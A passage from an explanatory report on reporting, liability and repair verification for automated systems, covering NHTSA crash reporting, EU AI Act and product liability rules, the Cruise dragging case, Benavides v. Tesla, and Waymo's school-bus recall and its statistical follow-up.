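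*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they were stationary. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same problem with redacted federal records that November. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell from such records whether the crashes had a common cause.

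Other events never enter the records. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has not crashed, so its owner doesn't have to report it under the order. Companies also don't have to report Level 2 crashes that only damage property, or the number of miles their cars drive. Without the mileage, crash counts can mislead. A company with 30 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in a million miles, but it looks worse in the records because it had three times as many crashes.

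In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged for now. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says that the agency can ask for mileage and other details when it investigates. The agency also rejected independent verification of reports because it would delay them. That is a good reason not to verify a report due in five days, but the agency could still check a sample a month later. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could add such checks then.

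Late reports are a further weakness. In August 2025, NHTSA began auditing Tesla because some of the company's crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's letter to the company, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists more than 120 potentially late reports. In the letter, NHTSA also asks about crashes that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims but that Tesla may never have reported.

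The maximum penalty is $27,874 a day for each violation, so a report six months late could cost about $5 million. That would hurt a start-up, but it is a small sum for a large carmaker, especially if the report would have led to a recall.

The system can also work quickly. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its formal report on the 28th. Also on the 28th, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street with many children.

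### The uncertain start of Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules in the first three sections of Chapter III, but not Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. However, one of the postponed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

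Implementation of the AI Act is also behind schedule. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported in the summer that the Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports, which was due in August 2025, and that several member states had yet to appoint authorities to supervise AI systems. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), the draft guidance covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. A provider could therefore have to report an injury even if a doctor made the final decision.

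The article covers less of medicine and transport than its wording first suggests. For medical devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law, because the EU's device rules already require reports of deaths and injuries. It does not apply to cars.

A wrongful arrest after a face recognition match could count as a serious incident, since the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the software company may never hear about the arrest. Article 26 will require the police to inform the company, with an exception for sensitive operational data, but the article does not apply yet.

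The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to investigate after reporting an incident, and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This requirement to notify first may be the most useful rule for investigators, because without it a company could overwrite the faulty version with an update and nobody could rerun it.

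### Cruise's incomplete account

A company can meet its reporting deadline and still leave out the main fact. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped.

The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, as it was designed to do after some crashes. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

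By the time Cruise met officials the next day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to play the full video and let the officials see for themselves. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had seen only a version that ended at the first stop, which Cruise disputed. The company also gave journalists a clip that ended before the dragging and omitted the dragging from its first written report to NHTSA.

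Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what had happened. The firm interviewed 88 people and published its findings in January 2024. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive regulators. Managers had concentrated on correcting news stories that wrongly said the Cruise car had caused the first collision.

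Cruise paid for this review, which is a reason to treat its conclusions about the company's motives with some caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on bad connections and poor coordination.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles, October 2023 | Suspended its driverless permits |
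| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million, and extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000, in an agreement that deferred prosecution |

The fines total about $2.1 million. General Motors reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, and in December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. A regulator that can take cars off the road therefore has more power over a company than one that can only fine it for a bad report.

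The officials on 3 October didn't know that the car had moved a second time, so a better explanation of the software would not have helped them. The current order might not prevent a repeat, because the company still writes its own account of the crash. A simple remedy would be to require the video and event log for every serious crash, from 30 seconds before the first contact until the car's final stop.

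### What an injured person has to prove

In a typical product liability case, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. They do not always have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product can be defective because of its design, even if every part works as intended, or because a warning is missing or misleading.

The harm is usually easy to document. The other two elements are expensive to prove when the product is a trained model, because an expert cannot open the code and point to a faulty line. The expert may need the event log, the exact version of the software, the company's test results, earlier complaints and a way to rerun the incident. The company normally holds all of these.

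Suppose a delivery robot breaks a man's wrist, and a court would award him $60,000, but experts would charge $150,000 to establish the defect. He is unlikely to find a lawyer who will take the case, however strong it is. Courts therefore mostly hear about deaths and very serious injuries, and small failures that could have warned of a large one may never come before a judge.

### Benavides v. Tesla

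On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly injured.

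Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They also said the name "Autopilot" and public claims by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had led drivers to trust the system too much. McGee, who had settled with them separately, told the jury that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

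Tesla replied that McGee had caused the crash. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking, and he admitted that he had not been looking at the road. The company said no car available in 2019 would have prevented the collision.

For years the two sides disagreed about what the car had recorded. A Florida Highway Patrol investigator tried to get the car's data soon after the crash but did not receive the full Autopilot record. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it could not find the detailed "snapshot" that its cars create in a collision. The plaintiffs hired a hacker known as greentheonly to examine a copy of the data on the car's Autopilot computer. The hacker found that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy.

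Tesla then found the file on its servers. It told the jury it had made an honest mistake and had not hidden anything. The plaintiffs could use the snapshot to show that Autopilot had been on and had not told McGee to take over before the crash. They still had to persuade the jury that this made the car defective.

The evidence about the missing file probably also affected the jury's trust in Tesla. That trust came up several times at the trial, including in closing arguments, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Even if Tesla's explanation was true, its failure to find the file made the company easier to portray as one that misled people.

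In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent, and put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, Electrek (2026) reports.

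Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to set the verdict aside, partly because the jury had heard Musk's statements about Autopilot. She refused in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla still blames driver error and wants the damages reduced or overturned. Business groups support the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) says the verdict would impose a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible.

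That last argument conflates whether Tesla deserves punishment with how large the award can be. A company that is a third at fault can still deserve punishment, for example if it knowingly exaggerated what a safety system could do. The size of the award is easier to challenge, because Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Three times the plaintiffs' full losses is $387 million, more than the $200 million award, but three times Tesla's share is only about $128 million. The result of the appeal could therefore depend on which figure the judges multiply.

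The jury did not need an explanation of Autopilot's neural networks to reach its verdict. The arguments concerned where drivers could use the system, how it monitored them, what Tesla had told them and what the car did in the last seconds before the crash. The snapshot was the most technical evidence, and the plaintiffs needed a hacker to prove that Tesla had it.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

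A new EU directive makes it riskier for a company to withhold evidence. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so they may apply to a crash in 2030 if the car was sold before the new directive took effect. The new directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not list time spent in jail after a wrong face match, but it could cover a mental illness that results.

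The injured person still has to prove a defect, harm and causation. But once they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a model's raw weights might not be enough.

Trade secrets do not automatically block disclosure. The judge has to weigh the company's interests and can protect the material, for example by limiting who may read it or attend a hearing. The company can also ask for evidence from the claimant, such as phone records showing whether the driver was texting.

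The directive then lets courts presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

- **A defect**, if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Causation**, if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
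- **Either or both**, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption with its own evidence. In the apixaban case, suppose a court found the program defective because it hid how long ago the patient had been weighed. Bleeding is a typical result of too much apixaban, so the court could presume that the defect caused the ulcer to bleed. The supplier could respond with evidence that ibuprofen was the more likely cause. The patient would not need to explain how the program worked, but she would still need some evidence of her weight and the dose.

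These rules would have changed the dispute over the Benavides snapshot. If a company fails to produce such a file after a court order, the court presumes that the car was defective, whether or not the failure was deliberate. This gives the company a strong reason to search its servers thoroughly when first asked. The directive's preamble also says that a product can break a mandatory safety rule if it lacks the legally required means to log its operation. Claimants therefore have a reason to care about the AI Act's logging duties, once they apply.

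The third presumption is the most open to dispute because courts have to decide when proof is "excessively difficult". If they set the standard low, the presumption could apply to any maker of a neural network in almost every case. A high standard might require claimants to pay for most of the expert work before learning that proof was difficult enough for the presumption to apply.

The directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers, importers and others who supply a product, so a claim against a hospital for carelessly using a program that has no defect still depends on national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal to ease the burden of proof in such claims.

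Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. A directive binds governments and does not by itself impose duties on a private company. If a state is late, its courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant may not be able to rely on the new presumptions until parliament has acted. Lawyers should therefore check both when the product first went on sale and which national law was in force.

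### Rights to an explanation

People may want to know why an AI system affected them even if they have no claim for damages. Article 86 of the AI Act gives them the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of its main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

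The right covers most of the uses in the Act's Annex III, including face recognition by police, but other laws can restrict the right. It does not cover a medical device that is high-risk only because of the EU's product safety laws, so it would not help most patients who received a wrong dose. It also would not help someone hit by a car. Like Article 73, it has formally applied since August 2026 but depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk.

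In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted an older right in data protection law. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested she might not pay. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, did not want to reveal how it had assessed her and said the method was a trade secret.

The court ruled that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the agency had used and how. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a form she could understand. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the agency could tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

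The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. National law cannot automatically rule out access just because a trade secret is involved.

A counterfactual would be much less useful to someone arrested after a face search, because it doesn't show whether the police had other evidence. Article 86 is better in one respect, because it requires the deployer to explain the whole decision as well as the system's part in it. The ruling also concerned automated decisions under general data protection law, but police investigations fall under separate rules.

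### The UK's rules for automated vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle in advance who is legally responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely, and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes on that responsibility. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") generally cannot be guilty of offences such as dangerous driving or speeding.

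The user-in-charge keeps other duties, including insurance, and must take over when the car issues a proper takeover request. The immunity also applies only to authorised self-driving features. It would not protect a driver in McGee's position, because Autopilot requires constant supervision. It would not protect a safety driver in a test car like Uber's either, unless the car had already been authorised.

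A 2018 law makes the insurer pay for injuries when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective, which removes most of the expense. That technical dispute is left to the insurer and the manufacturer, two large companies that can both afford experts, but they may settle it in private, and the victim may never learn what went wrong.

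The 2024 Act partly deals with this by providing for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame. It also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them safety information that is false or misleading. A company that described the first impact in a crash but left out the dragging could face prosecution. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

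### The case against wide disclosure

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A rival with a carmaker's model weights and test data could save years of work, and a criminal might use details of a face recognition system to evade it. These reasons are weaker when the file would be shown only to a judge or to an expert who has promised confidentiality, which is how the EU court treated trade secrets. New Jersey's Supreme Court made a similar distinction for face searches when it required the defence to show why it needed source code. Armed forces have a stronger case for secrecy, but they could still publish the age of a target record.

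People can also game a system once they know how it works. A borrower who learned that a credit model rewarded one kind of account could open one without becoming any more likely to repay. This worry is much smaller for accidents, since a cyclist can gain little from knowing why a car braked late. Companies are more likely to game crash reporting. If regulators ranked carmakers by the number of crashes they reported, a carmaker could improve its rank by collecting less data from its cars and so learning of fewer crashes. NHTSA says that "notice" of a crash can come from any source, but the company with the best sensors will still tend to report the most.

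NHTSA estimates that complying with the crash order takes companies a combined 19,208 hours a year, or about two hours a report. That is roughly the work of ten full-time employees across 106 companies, so cost is a poor argument against this kind of reporting. Court-ordered disclosure can be far more expensive, because lawyers may have to search years of email and engineers may have to rebuild an old version of the software. A small firm might settle a weak claim to avoid that expense. The directive requires a plausible claim and a proportionate order, which should limit such settlements if judges apply the requirements strictly.

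The most serious objection to disclosure is that it may make engineers less candid. After an accident, they need to write things like "we should have caught this in testing". If they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read those words to a jury, they may say them only in private or not at all, and the next team will not learn from them. This effect is hard to measure, but it is plausible enough that American law already makes allowances for it. The law bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits, and courts generally cannot use a hospital's report of a device injury either. Federal courts also generally do not let a plaintiff cite a later repair as proof that the original product was defective.

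A company could abuse such protection by sending every damaging fact through its safety review and then claiming that all of it was confidential. A sensible rule would separate records of what happened from people's opinions about it. Logs, videos, software versions, test results and customer complaints should go to the regulator and be available to a court, whether or not a safety review has discussed them. The review's own analysis could stay out of damages claims, as long as the company has disclosed the facts behind it. Under this rule, Cruise would have had to hand over the video of the dragging at once, but its engineers could still have argued freely about why the car had pulled over.

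## Correcting the fault and checking that the correction worked

After an inquiry finds a cause, somebody has to change the system or the way people use it. The change may miss the cause, remove only one of several causes, or introduce a new fault, so engineers have to test the new version and then monitor it in use.

### A procedure for repairs

The order below suits most AI systems, whether they steer cars or suggest doses.

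1. Contain the risk before anyone knows the cause. If a dosing program has twice given the wrong dose of one drug, the hospital can switch it off for that drug the same day.
2. State the cause precisely enough that a test could prove it wrong. "The car was confused by the bus" is too vague. "The car drives on when it predicts that it is blocking the bus" is testable, because engineers can rerun the incident without that prediction.
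3. Choose a remedy that acts on the stated cause, and write down which other causes it leaves alone.
4. Test the old version on the recorded incident to confirm that it fails, then test the new one. Add variations that nobody used while designing the repair, and ordinary cases that the old version handled well.
5. Release the new version to a few vehicles, wards or offices first. While both versions are in use, compare them under the same conditions.
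6. Count the failures and also the occasions on which the system could have failed.
7. Decide before the release which result would reopen the investigation. Afterwards, people who want the repair to have worked will find it easy to explain away a bad result.

Explanation methods can help with steps 2 and 4 by suggesting causes and test cases. Engineers have five main remedies to choose from.

| Remedy | When it suits | Example | Main risk |
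|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The fault is in the weights | Adding X-rays from a new hospital to the training data | Cases that used to work may fail |
| Change a rule | A written rule or setting caused the harm | Uber's later software, which kept an object's history when its class changed | Other causes of the same failure remain |
| Restrict use | The dangerous conditions are known but a repair will take time | Keeping robotaxis off roads that are likely to flood | The restriction misses some dangerous conditions |
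| Change the human procedure | People lacked information, time or instructions | Weighing patients before renewing a prescription | Staff return to old habits |
| Withdraw the system | Nobody can find the cause, or the possible harm is too serious | Ending face searches that use very poor images | The replacement may be worse |

### Waymo's diagnosis of the school-bus fault

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about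 two million miles a week.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes judged that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

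Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The new software prioritized staying stopped for a bus over getting out of the way, and it reached all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, when every car already had the new software.

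### Violations after the update

School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing vehicles. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the school district, Austin ISD, released videos of 19 violations that Waymo cars committed between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In its letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district complained that five of the violations happened after that.

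Those five cases don't necessarily show that the repair failed. Waymo was still installing the software until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may have had the old version. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the software version in every incident, which would show whether the five cars had the new one.

A violation on 1 December is much harder to dismiss, because Waymo had finished updating the fleet two weeks earlier. The district said the violation showed that the changes had not resolved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo announced the recall four days after the violation and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

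The next well-documented case involved a remote human assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an Austin street at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then drove past. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. A fourth car passed, and the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

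The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Investigators will need to see the picture the assistant saw, which may have been poor or may have caught the lights between flashes. The question was also badly designed because it asked two things at once, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The wrong answer can fairly be called human error, but Waymo chose the question and allowed one mistaken reply to send the car past the bus.

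On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a manufacturer's repair was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified in the first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

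Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The query is still open and could lead to a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that opening the query is not a finding that the repair failed. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

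### Several causes of one failure

The recall report's diagnosis may well have been correct, since a car can pass a stopped school bus for more than one reason.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Would the new priority rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software ranks getting out of the way above staying still | Waymo's recall report | Yes |
| The software does not recognise the bus or its signals in time | Videos of cars that never visibly slowed; Waymo's later collection of data on the buses' lights | No |
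| A remote assistant gives a wrong answer | The NTSB's account of 12 January | No |

Part of the evidence for the second cause comes from *The Waymo School Bus Problem* by Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University. Koopman watched the videos and objected that many did not match the recall report, which describes cars that stopped or slowed and then moved off too early. The report mentions that the update included other improvements around school buses but does not describe them. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Waymo collected data on Austin's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise the signals.

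Austin's figures fit this explanation. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the diagnosed fault, so at least seven of the district's 19 violations had another cause or no known one. Those seven occurred over about twelve and a half weeks, a rate of 0.56 a week. About 13 school weeks passed between the end of the rollout and early March, excluding three weeks of holidays. If the update had completely removed the diagnosed fault and changed nothing else, the district would have expected about seven more violations in that time. By early March it had issued 25 tickets, six more than in mid-November.

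These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that the update worked as intended and that the remaining violations had other causes. They also show why NHTSA's statement about a "majority" should be read carefully. The diagnosed fault was widespread for about two months before the rollout ended, and the query came almost a year after that. If 20 incidents had happened in those two months and 30 in the following year, most would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 2.5.

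Waymo's engineers explained why certain cars had passed stopped school buses. To protect children, they also needed to list every way a car could make this mistake and test each one. The list would include failing to see the bus, misreading its lights, setting off too early and following bad advice.

### How long a clean record has to last

Suppose violations occur independently at a steady rate of r a day. The chance of seeing none in t days is then

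P(none) = e^(−rt)

Waymo received 12 citations in 51 days, so r = 12/51, or 0.235 a day (about 1.65 a week). If that rate were unchanged, the chance of no citations in t days would fall to 5 per cent when rt is about 3, which takes 3/0.235 = 12.8 days. Thirteen days without a citation would therefore be evidence, at the usual 95 per cent level, that the rate had fallen.

That is evidence of some improvement, but a much longer record is needed to show that the failure has become rare. The table assumes that the cars keep meeting the same number of stopped buses.

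| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Time needed without a violation |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 1.65 a week | 13 days |
| The rate is below one a month | 3 months |
| The rate is below one a year | 3 years |
| The rate is below one in ten years | 30 years |

If one violation occurs, the company would need longer, about 4.7 years in total, to show that the rate is below one a year.

The Austin record shows that a short test proves little. Thirteen full days passed between the end of the rollout on 17 November and the violation on 1 December. If no car passed a stopped bus in that time, the fleet had just met the 95 per cent standard when it failed again. The test was also easier than it looks, because the period included Thanksgiving and school buses ran on fewer days.

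Several other things can distort the calculation. Twelve events are a small sample, so the true rate before the update could have been about half the measured one, and Waymo would then have needed about 25 days without a violation instead of 13. If the fleet doubles, the cars meet roughly twice as many buses, so a constant number of violations would be an improvement. Reports also arrive late: the district learned of three of its 19 violations between 18 and 20 November, although all 19 had happened by the 14th. A citation usually requires a camera on the bus, so a city without cameras could have many violations but no citations.

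Counting violations per encounter with a stopped school bus adjusts for school holidays and changes in fleet size. NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each vehicle had, and the answer would provide the number needed to calculate this rate. Internal monitoring could also shorten the time needed to tell whether the correction worked. Waymo found the first known case of the fault through its own monitoring, not through a citation. If monitoring catches ten early departures for every one that leads to a citation, an improvement should become visible in about a tenth of the time.

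The same method applies to Waymo's reply. If its cars received no citations from the start of April to early November, that covers roughly 20 school weeks, excluding the summer. This supports a rate below 0.15 citations a week, or about five in a school year. That would be a large improvement on the previous autumn, but it does not show that the problem is over. If NHTSA published monthly incident counts, readers could see whether uncited violations also stopped in March.

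### Operating while a repair is unproven

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. In January it said that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than a human benchmark, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

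Koopman replies that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation, so a good average does not excuse repeatedly driving dangerously in one of them. Koopman also compares 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars with a rate of roughly 1 per cent among the city's human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car and so meets more buses.

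Waymo's safety record is relevant to the district's demand, which covered more than eight hours a day, because some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, and human drivers also hit pedestrians. But the record is not an argument against narrower restrictions. Koopman suggests avoiding scheduled bus stops when children use them, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The second rule would delay passengers by a few minutes, and the car in January would not have needed confirmation that the signals were on. Waymo should have adopted a similar rule by 1 December at the latest.

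Waymo did restrict its cars in other cases. On 20 April 2026, one of them detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed but kept driving, although the water was too deep to cross. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company tightened its limits that day on where and in what weather its cars could operate, while it developed a permanent remedy.

A restriction can fail too, particularly if the company lifts it too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had introduced measures to deal with freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo then restricted freeway driving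 again until it could find and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* groups the buses, floods and construction zones as cases in which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed. Koopman doubts that a company can track every hazard well enough for such restrictions to work. That is a good reason to make a temporary restriction wider than the known incidents seem to require. After the events in Phoenix, for example, Waymo could have kept its cars off all freeways until the new software was ready.

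### Tesla's Autopilot recall and driver attention

Waymo owns its cars and can change how all of them drive. A repair is harder to verify when it depends on customers paying more attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to the company's report, as quoted by NHTSA. The recall followed an investigation of more than two years.

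The remedy was another software update. It made some alerts larger, moved them closer to the driver's line of sight, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Tesla could easily check that the larger alerts appeared. But the repair works only if drivers look at the road more, and checking that requires measuring what drivers do.

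By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, almost 99 per cent, had the update, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate, but it does not show whether the update affected drivers' attention.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had fixed the safety problem. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could readily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot was adequate to fix safety threat*. The drivers who most need such a restriction may be the least likely to opt in. NHTSA tested cars with and without the update and could not find a difference in when the warning sequence began. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA also asked how Tesla had used human behaviour to test the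 remedy.

IoT World Today reported 20 more crashes since the update. That number means little without the mileage, so NHTSA asked for the mileage and the numbers of suspensions and warnings to hold the wheel. These figures can also be hard to interpret, because a rise in suspensions could mean that drivers had become less attentive or that the software had become better at detecting inattention.

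Tesla could have learned more clearly whether its update worked by sending it to a random half of its cars first and comparing how long drivers in each group looked away from the road. Waymo could similarly test a new question for its remote assistants by measuring how often they answer it correctly in replays of bus stops. The flags added to Maven since the Minab strike need a similar test.

A regulator can close an investigation without establishing that a repair worked. In 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature for moving a car remotely, after Tesla had issued six updates. The agency cited the low frequency and severity of the incidents, but Electrek reports that it expressly did not rule out a safety defect. The agency can reopen the inquiry if more incidents follow.

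### New faults introduced by updates

Waymo's November software was meant to correct a fault that an earlier update had created. The features that made cars give way to priority vehicles existed before August, but they caused this behaviour only when combined with the new prediction method. Testing each part separately might not have revealed the fault. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o probably went wrong in a similar way, since each of its training changes had looked beneficial on its own.

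This also limits what a good safety record can show. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault. Those earlier miles are poor evidence about any behaviour that the new release could have changed, and with a retrained network it is hard to know which behaviours those are. Koopman argues that miles driven with old software provide little evidence about the current version. That goes somewhat too far, because most of a system may stay the same between releases.

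Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping a library of recorded situations and running every new version on all of them. The library should include past failures and ordinary successes, such as a car waiting properly while children board a bus. If the August software had driven off in such a replay, Waymo could have found the fault before releasing the software. Its recall report does not say whether the company ran such a test. The other vehicles in a recording cannot react when the new software behaves differently, so engineers also need simulations in which those vehicles can react.

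Urgency makes thorough testing harder. Waymo began installing its correction six days after the committee approved it, and a longer test would have kept vehicles with the known fault on the road for longer. A company can partly avoid this conflict by restricting the system immediately and taking more time over the software.

Engineers should also look for related faults. In the bus case, a rule about getting out of the way overrode the need to stay still. In its construction-zone recall, Waymo reported that its software had sometimes wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. The two faults may be unrelated in the code, but in both, one safety goal overrode another. If engineers had looked for other pairs of goals that could conflict after the first fault, they might have found the second before seven cars drove between the cones.
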